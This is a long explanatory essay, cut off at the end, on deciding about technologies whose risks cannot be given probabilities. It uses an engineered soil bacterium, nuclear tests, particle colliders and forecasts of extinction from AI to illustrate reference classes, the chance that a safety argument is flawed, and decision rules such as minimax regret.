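# Responding to technology risks that cannot be quantified: cautious exploration, preparation, and restraint about drastic measures

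## Risks that cannot be given a probability, and the four-part response

Some new technologies, such as engineered organisms and advanced artificial intelligence, could do great harm, but nobody can say how likely the harm is or list all the forms it could take. The usual way to handle a danger is to multiply the size of each possible loss by its probability and compare the totals, which can't be done without probabilities. One recommended response has four parts: exploring the unknown cautiously, preparing for harms that are plausible but unquantified, avoiding drastic measures that could be destabilising, and acting provisionally on what people already understand concretely.

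Suppose an environment ministry receives an application to release a soil bacterium engineered to supply nitrogen to wheat, so that farmers can buy less fertiliser. Bacteria multiply and spread, so the ministry could not remove them all once they were in the fields. Officials list what might go wrong, and they know much more about some of the risks than others. Lorries carrying the cultures will sometimes crash, and decades of accident records give the rate. Surplus nitrogen will wash into streams and feed algae, a process that farm advisers understand well. The bacterium might also pass its new genes to wild relatives. Microbiologists agree that this can happen, but they disagree about what it would do to a field and have no figure for it. There may also be risks missing from the list because nobody has thought of them.

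### Risk, deep uncertainty and unknown unknowns

The lorry crashes are a risk in the strict sense because people know the possible outcomes and can give them credible probabilities. In ordinary speech "risk" covers any uncertainty. The strict usage goes back to the American economist Frank Knight, who used "risk" in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Knight, who was trying to explain where profit comes from, considered a measurable danger hardly an uncertainty at all, since a firm can insure against it and count the premium as a cost. The ministry can treat the lorry crashes the same way.

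It cannot do that with the wild relatives, where it faces deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives the standard definition: analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into that model, or how to value the results. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still uses the same three elements. The third is easy to overlook, but even with perfect soil science, the farmers and the conservationists might never agree on how much cheap wheat would justify a changed soil.

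Using the wrong model does more damage to a forecast than putting a wrong number into a good model. Most forecasters for the Channel Tunnel left out budget airlines and the ferry companies' price cuts. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than they had predicted. More careful arithmetic would have helped very little, because it would not have added the missing competition to their models.

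Unknown unknowns are possible outcomes that nobody has yet thought of, so nobody can list or weigh them. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrate this with a fair six-sided die that has only three sides in view, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, if none of the hidden sides has one, and at most 4/6, if all three do. That range is wide but usable. The hidden sides could also have symbols nobody has imagined, and we can say only that the combined chance of rolling one of those is at most 3/6. With a new technology, even that limit doesn't apply, because nobody knows how many outcomes are possible.

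American weapons developers were complaining of "unk-unks", or unknown unknowns, by the late 1960s. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made the full phrase famous at a briefing in February 2002. An example from aviation is the metal fatigue that brought down de Havilland Comet airliners in the 1950s.

Knight seems to have assumed that people could name the events whose probabilities they didn't know. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), advanced AI is a worse case because analysts cannot list all the relevant events, and probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list has no end. The paper proposes that people systematically invent plausible catastrophes and then analyse them. This should identify some risks that nobody had imagined, though they would still be unquantified. It cannot show that the list is complete, and a long list of vivid scenarios may make people feel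 that it is.

Decision-makers are also uncertain about the effects of their own choices. *What are the odds?* (2025), an article on existential risk from AI (the danger that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), separates "state-space uncertainty", roughly whether the list of possible situations is right, from "option uncertainty", roughly what a given choice would bring about. Officials assessing the bacterium tend to worry about the first, but they also face the second with every rule they might impose on it.

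### What does not follow from having no number

A danger can be large even if nobody can estimate it. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander's reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, criticizes the inference people sometimes make from "nobody can estimate this danger" to "it is small". Alexander put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33%, so he thought AI would probably go well, but he argued that the inference would still be a bad one if it did. Similarly, a past decision to approve a technology can have been reckless even if it happened to end well.

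Governments do not usually wait for full figures before they act. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, policymakers have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the harm. The article also acknowledges that the uncertainty about AI is currently greater than in any of those fields. These precedents show that acting without a number is normal, but they are less help in choosing what to do, which the four rules address.

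### The four rules

1. Explore the unknown cautiously. This answers unknown unknowns. Officials cannot find them by thinking harder at a desk, so they have to meet them somewhere, and a sealed greenhouse is a better place for it than a whole province. Cautious exploration means learning about a technology through trials small, contained and reversible enough that people can survive a bad surprise.

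2. Prepare for harms that are plausible but unquantified. Gene transfer to wild bacteria is such a harm: it has a name and no number. Preparation means building the ability to notice, withstand or respond to a harm before knowing whether it will come. The ministry could sample the soil now, for comparison later, and pay a laboratory to find a treatment that kills the strain. Some of this can wait and some cannot, a distinction that researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, take up for AI in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The soil samples cannot wait, since after a wide release there may be no untouched soil left to sample.

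3. Avoid drastic measures that could destabilise things. A drastic measure is an intervention that is wide in scope, hard to reverse and based on anticipated harm that nobody has demonstrated. The ignorance at issue is about the remedy. A permanent ban on all engineered microbes would keep the bacterium out of the wheat, and would also stop the production of insulin, much of which comes from engineered microbes. In AI the argument is over halting the most advanced work, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes.

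4. Act provisionally on what is concretely understood. Nobody doubts that nitrogen washes into streams, though the amount in a given valley may be unclear. Provisional action is a limited measure based on an understood mechanism, with a stated date or trigger for revising it. A trigger is an observation, agreed in advance, that starts, tightens or ends a measure. The ministry could require a strip of untreated land beside every stream for two seasons, and write down beforehand the nitrate reading at which the strip must widen.

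In practice, the order of the work differs from the order of the list. The ministry first sorts its worries and sends anything with a credible probability, like the lorries, to ordinary risk analysis. It can make the untreated strips a condition of the first field plot. Preparation also has to come before that plot, because officials learn very little from a trial without baseline samples, and a trial is hard to stop without a way to kill the strain. If something odd happens once the trial begins, what was an unknown unknown becomes a harm the officials can add to their list and prepare for. If later trials show why it happens, they can write a provisional measure against it. Restraint applies throughout, because each surprise will prompt someone to ask the minister for a ban.

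A licence for small trials is likely to be a robust option here, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures, even if it is best in none. In some futures it will do much worse than the best option. Suppose the bacterium is harmless, and a full release would have saved farmers 100 million euros in the first year while the trial plots saved them 2 million. The regret of choosing trials is then 98 million euros, the gap in that future between what the trials yielded and what the best option would have yielded. But trials also have option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, because the ministry can still release the bacterium after a trial but cannot go back to a trial after a release. There are several formal rules for weighing such trade-offs without probabilities, and they do not always favour the same option.

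The third rule, restraint about drastic measures, covers only responses to a feared harm. Full commercial release of the bacterium would be as wide and as hard to undo as a ban, but nobody proposes it out of fear, so only the first rule, cautious exploration, restricts it. A ministry that applied the third rule but not the first would refuse the ban and approve the release, and could claim to have followed good advice. Critics who suspect that "avoid drastic measures" is a polite way of siding with developers are right about that ministry, but not about one that applies all four rules, because it would also make the developer start small.

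### The precautionary and proactionary principles

The older and better-known guide is the precautionary principle, which is a family of rules. Under the weaker ones, lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay guarding against it, while the stronger ones require people to prevent such a harm. The principle grew out of German environmental law in the 1970s, when legislators restricted substances they suspected of damaging forests without waiting for conclusive evidence. Treaties and declarations now contain at least 14 versions of it.

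Governments adopted the best-known weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, a state facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes an excuse for doing nothing, but it leaves open what the ministry should do about its bacterium. The cost condition is also hard to apply when nobody can say how much harm a measure would avert.

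The strong version comes from the Wingspread Statement, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998. The statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some of the causal links, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It omits the words "serious or irreversible" and the condition about cost.

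Max More, a transhumanist philosopher (transhumanists favour using technology to overcome human limits), reversed that burden. In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he argued that the freedom to innovate is so valuable that those who want to restrict a technology must justify the restriction, and should count the benefits it would forgo. His main complaint about precaution is that its supporters treat restrictions as harmless, when a rule that slows growth or keeps out a useful product can also lead to deaths. This criticism is fair against the Wingspread wording but weaker against Rio, which has a cost condition, though More called every version inadequate.

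Under deep uncertainty, whoever carries the burden of proof loses under both the Wingspread and proactionary rules. Under the Wingspread rule, the applicant cannot prove that the bacterium is safe, because nobody can rule out effects that nobody has imagined. Under the proactionary rule, an opponent cannot meet More's test, because More would consider restrictions only where the possible impact has "both significant probability and severity", and the probability is unknown. If the ministry adopts either rule, it has in effect decided the case before looking at any evidence about the bacterium. Under the four rules it can give a more graded answer, such as a greenhouse trial this year and untreated strips beside the streams if a field plot follows.

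The four rules are compatible with Rio, and they overlap with More's principle further than his polemic suggests. More wanted people to learn by acting and restrictions to be proportionate. The draft he released for public comment after a 2004 conference had no provision for reviewing decisions, but by version 1.2 he had added a trigger requiring decision-makers to reconsider. The main conflict is over preparation. More would deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones, so a ministry with a tight budget and many proven threats would never take the soil samples.

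### Where the advice comes from

The four rules have several sources. The closest in spirit is *Call to Vigilance* (2021), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It closed a series arguing that this could be the most important century in history, largely because of AI. Karnofsky told readers to take whatever "robustly good actions" they could, rather than rushing to "do something" and moving on. Otherwise, they should get into a better position to act later, for instance by learning about AI or changing careers.

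Karnofsky gave transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. But he was not confident about which actions would help and which would do harm. It is therefore possible to forecast when a technology will arrive and still be deeply uncertain about how to respond to it. In the essay, he advised individuals to be ready, show restraint and prefer robust options. He did not discuss contained trials or measures with an expiry date.

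Decision analysis and law are more useful for risks that cannot be given a probability. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a step is irreversible and knowledge is still growing, even a society that is not averse to risk should favour choices that keep it flexible. This is much of the case for starting small. Lempert and colleagues advised planners to look for robust strategies rather than optimal ones, and to make them robust by adapting them as information comes in. When they tested this on global sustainable development, using computer models of very many possible futures, no fixed strategy was robust across them. French constitutional law comes closest to the fourth rule. The Charter for the Environment requires public authorities to assess the risk of environmental damage that could be serious and irreversible, even if current science cannot predict it, and to adopt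 temporary measures in proportion to that risk.

People disagree about how far ahead anyone can usefully prepare. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the present with the start of the industrial revolution. They argue that people then could sensibly have thought about an industrial world and prepared for it, but would have wasted their time trying to predict electricity or computers.

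## Checking whether a probability can be trusted

Before the environment ministry can apply ordinary risk analysis to a risk, it has to decide whether it can trust the probability it has been given. Suppose the company behind the nitrogen bacterium submits a safety study in which its scientists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that the engineered genes will ruin the province's soil. The officials can use the figure as it stands, as they do with the accident rate for lorries. They can also widen it into a range, or set it aside and choose by a method that needs no probabilities.

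A range is good enough when every value in it leads to the same decision. If the officials would require a sealed greenhouse at any risk above one in 10,000, and they believe the risk is between one in 1,000 and one in ten, they don't need a more precise estimate. If they would approve a field trial at one in 1,000 but refuse it at one in ten, they can't decide from that range alone.

### What to check

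An insurer prices a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that car-accident estimates might vary by 20% depending on which records the insurer uses, which is accurate enough for insurance. The choice is harder for political events. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, each with its own frequency. A practical test is to try several defensible classes and see how much the estimates differ. For the bacterium, comparing it with microbes that farmers already spread on their fields would give a low estimate of the risk, and comparing it with invasive species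 would give a much higher one.

A well-tested mechanism can sometimes make up for having few recorded events. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them because the same physics governs both. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends a similar test for any method that also predicts smaller, more common accidents, in which those predictions are compared with the accidents that have happened. The company could pass part of this test if its scientists correctly predicted how often genes move between bacteria in greenhouse pots, but the effect of those genes on a field would still be untested.

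A good forecasting record helps show whether a new forecast can be trusted if the forecaster's past questions resemble the new one. For very rare events, the record is nearly useless. To show why, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that we don't yet know how much that skill declines on unusual ones.

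Officials can also ask whether independent methods agree. Two consultants who use the same soil model are in effect giving one opinion. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that researchers try to reach the same figure from different theories. They also suggest splitting the assessors into two teams, one that aims for an objective estimate and one that argues that the danger is real, and having them take turns criticising each other's work.

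The lorry figures do well on all of these checks. Few estimates for new technologies will, but a strong result on one check can make up for a weak result on another, as it does for asteroids. Independent methods matter most when the estimated probability is very small, because if the catastrophe does happen, the most likely explanation is that the estimate was wrong.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

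Ord and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put this into a formula, in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound. The company's scientists have estimated P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound, but the ministry wants P(X), the overall probability, which also accounts for the possibility that the argument is unsound.

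The argument is either sound or flawed, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that do not overlap:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Applying that to each part gives:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The company's figure for P(X|A) is one in a billion. Suppose its argument looks very solid, so that the officials allow only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw. Suppose they also think that even a flawed argument would leave ruined soil unlikely, and put that chance at one in a thousand too. Then:

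P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the company's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, which covers the possibility of a flaw. Even if the scientists refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

The result depends heavily on how bad things would be if the argument failed. With the chance of a flaw held at one in a thousand, it changes like this:

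| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |

Retractions and error rates give some evidence of how often scientific arguments contain flaws. Journals in a large biomedical database retract about six in every 100,000 papers. One team estimated that the retraction rate would be between one and ten in a thousand if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. One in a thousand therefore looks generous to the company. But many of these errors are harmless, and a rounding mistake in the study would not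 make damage to the soil more likely.

The formula's main weakness, which Ord and colleagues concede, is that people have very little idea what value to give P(X|not A), so one in a million is no better grounded than one in a billion. The formula is useful for showing that officials cannot use a tiny probability as it stands, but it does not give them a reliable replacement.

It is more useful for finding where an argument is weak. Ord and colleagues say that an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, after one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. If the ministry's reviewers were 99.9% confident in the genetics, 99%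 confident in the model of the soil and 99.9% confident in the arithmetic, the chance that all three held would be 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.999, or about 98.8%. Most of the remaining 1.2% comes from the soil model, so the reviewers should spend their time checking that.

Uncertainty about an argument can lower a middling probability as easily as raise it, but it tends to raise a figure like one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. There is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do that, they say, so not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, and the two dangers cancel out. The bacterium is different because microbiologists know a way for its genes to spread.

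Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the reader would still have to raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### Burning the atmosphere

During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, the physicist Edward Teller reportedly calculated that a fission explosion might start runaway fusion in the air. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the worry to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division. The physicists concluded that it could not happen, because the heated air would lose energy to radiation faster than the reactions could supply it.

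People often put the odds of a nuclear weapon setting the planet on fire at three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces that figure to an article the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, had told her that he would have stopped work if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. The number began as Compton's limit, but by 1975 a professor of radiation physics, Horace Dudley, was citing it as the probability itself. Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." A famous probability may have no calculation behind it, so officials should ask to see one.

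In the formula, Bethe's claim means that P(X|A) is zero, but the argument could still be flawed. If the chance of a flaw had been one in a thousand, the total risk would have stayed under Compton's limit only if the chance of ignition, given a flawed argument, was less than three in a thousand.

There was no reference class, but the mechanism was strong because physicists understood the electrical forces between nuclei well. The three scientists who wrote up the calculation in 1946 deliberately chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, but still asked for further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts. The Livermore weapons laboratory later rechecked the question with very conservative calculations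 and again found ignition impossible. Those calculations are good reason to believe Bethe now, but they don't support the decision to test in July 1945, because nobody had them then.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Ord and colleagues put the predicted yield at 4 to 8 megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) at 5 to 6, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020) at 6 to 7. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over about 7,000 square miles and overexposed an estimated 665 Marshall Islanders to radiation. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the 23 crew died of radiation poisoning.

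The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, the more common of lithium's two natural forms. Fast neutrons can split lithium-7, releasing tritium, which is good fusion fuel. Ord and colleagues accept this explanation and use the test as their main example of a model that left something out.

According to *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024), lithium-7 does not explain the error in the bomb's predicted yield. Bates and Chadwick work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Physicists did know little beforehand about how readily lithium-7 produces tritium, and their estimate rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But in modern Los Alamos simulations, lithium-7 added little to the yield. Bates and Chadwick asked colleagues at Livermore to check with their own software, and the results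 were similar. The error may have come from the equations for how the bomb's materials behaved, but Bates and Chadwick think the full reason may never be known.

The prediction still failed by about a factor of two, in a serious experiment run by experts who knew the stakes, so the case remains good evidence that P(not A) can be large. The true yield was also outside all of the designers' ranges. A range that comes from varying the inputs to one model doesn't account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong. People reviewing an accident also tend to stop looking once they have found a plausible mistake, and in the lithium case the wrong explanation lasted for decades.

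### The colliders

Particle physicists have made some of the most careful attempts to limit the estimated probability of a catastrophe. One fear about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven in New York, was that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, many of them more violent, and have not destroyed the Moon or the stars. Using this evidence, one team put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

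Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in the team's argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

The wider argument from cosmic rays did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a destroyed planet has no observers left. When they corrected for this, they got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, below the earlier limit. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the chance of a flaw is not the same as the chance of disaster.

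The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was that it would create black holes. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this fear with three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. Several theories imply that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not evaporate, it would be dangerous only if it lost its electric charge quickly, and current physics suggests it could not. If it could, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

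Using three arguments is the best available answer to the formula because it directly reduces P(not A), the chance that the argument fails. If each argument had a one-in-100 chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together only once in a million. The failures may not be wholly unrelated, since the same two physicists wrote all three arguments.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but in a talk at Oxford Mangano gave one of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), such a number is far more likely to be wrong than the event it describes is to happen. Reviewers can ignore the number and still accept Giddings and Mangano's arguments.

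Ord and colleagues asked for further study before CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, relied on the safety report alone. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster must then stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If there were a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety case was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. The researchers knew of no argument for a figure that low. It is hard to see how anyone could have estimated what black holes would do if the current theories about them were wrong. A regulator in this position will usually learn more by commissioning another argument, by different people using different evidence, than by asking for the chance of disaster if the first argument is flawed.

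### The dispute over AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. No past event is similar enough to serve as a reference class. Physicists had theories to calculate with, but nobody has a tested theory of how AI might escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor call the forecasts "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they rest on personal judgement.

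Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events) spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

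Narayanan and Kapoor also think the figures are probably too high. People who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule also gives forecasters a reason to err upwards, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens can never recover. Both suspicions are plausible, but nobody can measure the bias, for the same reason they can't measure forecasters' skill.

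Superforecasters have done badly on AI, despite their record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

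The largest forecasting error was also in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd judges that AI probably solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or jobs by now.

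These misses were not independent, since Todd says many of his own depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Someone who can predict how quickly AI will improve may still be unable to predict whether it will kill anyone. Todd's results weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' low extinction figures, but they give no reason to adopt the experts' higher ones.

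Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that people should revise as evidence arrives, reply that people who refuse to give a number are still betting when they make a decision. Suppose a ban on the bacterium would cost farmers 100 million euros, and ruined soil would cost 100 billion. If the ministry only weighs expected costs, a ban is worthwhile when the chance of ruin is above one in a thousand. An official who approves the release is acting as if the chance were lower, even if they say nobody can know it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this argument about AI. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to use rough expert judgements, as the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* did.

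The Bayesians are right that the ministry is betting, but the bet shows only whether the official has treated the probability as above or below one in a thousand. It provides no evidence that the official is correct. Narayanan and Kapoor would let companies and private citizens use such judgements, but they think governments should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong argument against presenting 3% as a finding, but a much weaker one for leaving AI alone, because people exposed to a danger can also reasonably reject the belief that it is negligible.

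The range of tournament estimates could support a cheap precaution. If a precaution is worth taking at a risk of 0.1%, at least three-quarters of the AI experts and at least half of the superforecasters gave estimates high enough to justify it. The range could not settle whether to take a costly measure that makes sense only above 5%. It shows only how far opinions differ, and the forecasters may all be wrong in the same direction. Governments should set the figures aside when making large decisions.

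### Not knowing is no evidence of safety

Setting a probability aside is different from setting it to zero, and Alexander calls confusing the two the "safe uncertainty fallacy". He was answering Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the results of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of printing or fossil fuels, and that people should therefore "take the plunge".

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander considers three possible ways to improve this argument. The first is that the danger is small because none of the hundred or so major inventions since farming has wiped out humanity. He answers with a different reference class. About a dozen times, a more intelligent human species has appeared and its predecessor has died out, which gives a base rate of about 100%. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures and so has a 1% chance, but anyone can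 make that chance smaller by dividing the other futures more finely. The third is that people should ignore a danger until someone proves it. Alexander compares this with the doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

These replies succeed, but Alexander's rule for total ignorance fails. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Suppose the ministry knows nothing about whether the bacterium will leave the soil unchanged, damage it slightly or ruin it. Only one of those can happen, yet the rule gives each a probability of 50%, for a total of 150%. As with the hundred futures, the answer depends on how someone divides the possibilities. Ignorance is no more evidence of danger than of safety, and the officials would do better to keep ruined soil on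 their list and leave its probability blank.

The list will also be incomplete. *Dark Speculation*, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors, describes a routine for extending it. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that has never happened. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and what it would cost, and revises those estimates as real events occur. The agency publishes the results and writes another story. This is meant to counter what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, people's tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than what has already happened.

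The idea comes from an American terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 the programme asked insurers to estimate the property damage, lost business and claims from injured workers if a car bomb went off at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified 100 pounds of TNT, the quantity of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest.

The insurers did not have to say how likely the bomb was, because they could estimate the losses from what they had insured near that corner. Underwriters who had to give the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI would have no more evidence than the forecasters in the tournament. The ministry could still estimate losses as the insurers did, by asking its agronomists what the province would lose in a year without a wheat harvest.

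## Choosing between options without probabilities

Once the environment ministry has decided not to use a probability, it still has to choose what to do about the nitrogen bacterium. Most formal rules for choosing without probabilities require a list of options, a list of states (the ways the world might turn out) and a score for each option in each state.

Suppose the officials have three options left. They could let the company sell the bacterium everywhere at once, release it in stages (starting with one valley and stopping if something goes wrong), or ban it. They consider only two states, one where the bacterium is benign and one where it is harmful, and assign a ban a value of zero in both.

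| Option | Bacterium is benign | Bacterium is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −100 |
| Staged release | 80 | −10 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

Staged release makes a benign bacterium worth less because most farmers have to wait for it, but it also limits the damage from a harmful one, which reaches only one valley before the officials stop the release. The scores are imaginary, but many real choices about technology are also between a bold option, a slow one and refusal.

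### Maximin and minimax regret

An official who follows maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −100 for full release, −10 for staged release and 0 for a ban, so the official bans the bacterium.

Only the worst outcome of each option matters under this rule. If a benign staged release were worth 80,000 instead of 80, the official would still give all of it up to avoid a possible loss of 10. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reviews how climate economists handle uncertainty and finds that maximin is often too conservative. The rule also conflicts with restraint about drastic measures, because it leads to a ban whenever the ban is the only option in the table with no possible loss.

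Under minimax regret, an option's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same case. If the bacterium is benign, full release is best, with a payoff of 100, so staged release has a regret of 20 and a ban has a regret of 100. If it is harmful, a ban is best, with a payoff of 0, so full release has a regret of 100 and staged release has a regret of 10. The official picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is staged release, at 20.

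| Option | Regret if benign | Regret if harmful | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Staged release | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Ban | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Staged release has the smallest maximum regret by a wide margin. This would remain true even if the loss from fully releasing a harmful bacterium were scored at a million instead of 100. The ban would do better only if the loss from a harmful staged release were scored above 100. The officials can therefore set aside how bad a full release might be and ask whether harm in one valley would stay there.

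Cai considers minimax regret less conservative than maximin. Economists have used minimax regret on real policy questions. Cai and two colleagues used it to work out how much to invest in agricultural research when nobody knows which of several paths the world's population and incomes will follow.

The minimax-regret rule also works when officials have a range for a probability but no single figure. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe a doctor who must either watch a patient or operate. Suppose an untreated illness scores 0, good health without surgery scores 1, and surgery always leaves the patient at 0.9. The doctor should operate if the probability of illness is above 10%, but knows only that it lies between 2% and 30%. Watching could score up to 0.2 worse than operating (30% minus 10%), while operating could score up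 to 0.08 worse than watching (10% minus 2%). Under minimax regret, the doctor therefore operates. In this two-option case, the doctor is in effect using the middle of the range, 16%, so the choice depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the upper end were 15%, the middle would be 8.5% and the doctor would watch.

### How likely harm would have to be

Officials who have no probability can still work out which probabilities would favour each option. Let p be the chance that the bacterium is harmful. The expected value of each option, its average score weighted by probability, is:

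Full release: 100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p

Staged release: 80(1 − p) − 10p = 80 − 90p

Ban: 0

Full release beats staged release when 100 − 200p is greater than 80 − 90p, or when p is below 20/110 (about 18%). The ban beats staged release when 80 − 90p is below zero, or when p is above 80/90 (about 89%). Staged release is best anywhere between those figures, so two officials who put the probability that the bacterium is dangerous at 25% and 75% would both choose it.

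A ban has the highest expected value only if harm is very likely. Many feared harms would get a probability well below 18%, and at 1% full release has the highest expected value in this table. That result depends on the score for disaster. If the loss from a harmful full release were 10,000 instead of 100, staged release would be best from about 0.2% upwards. So the case for starting small usually rests either on a fairly high chance of harm or on a loss much larger than the possible gain, and officials ought to say which.

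### A state for whatever nobody has thought of

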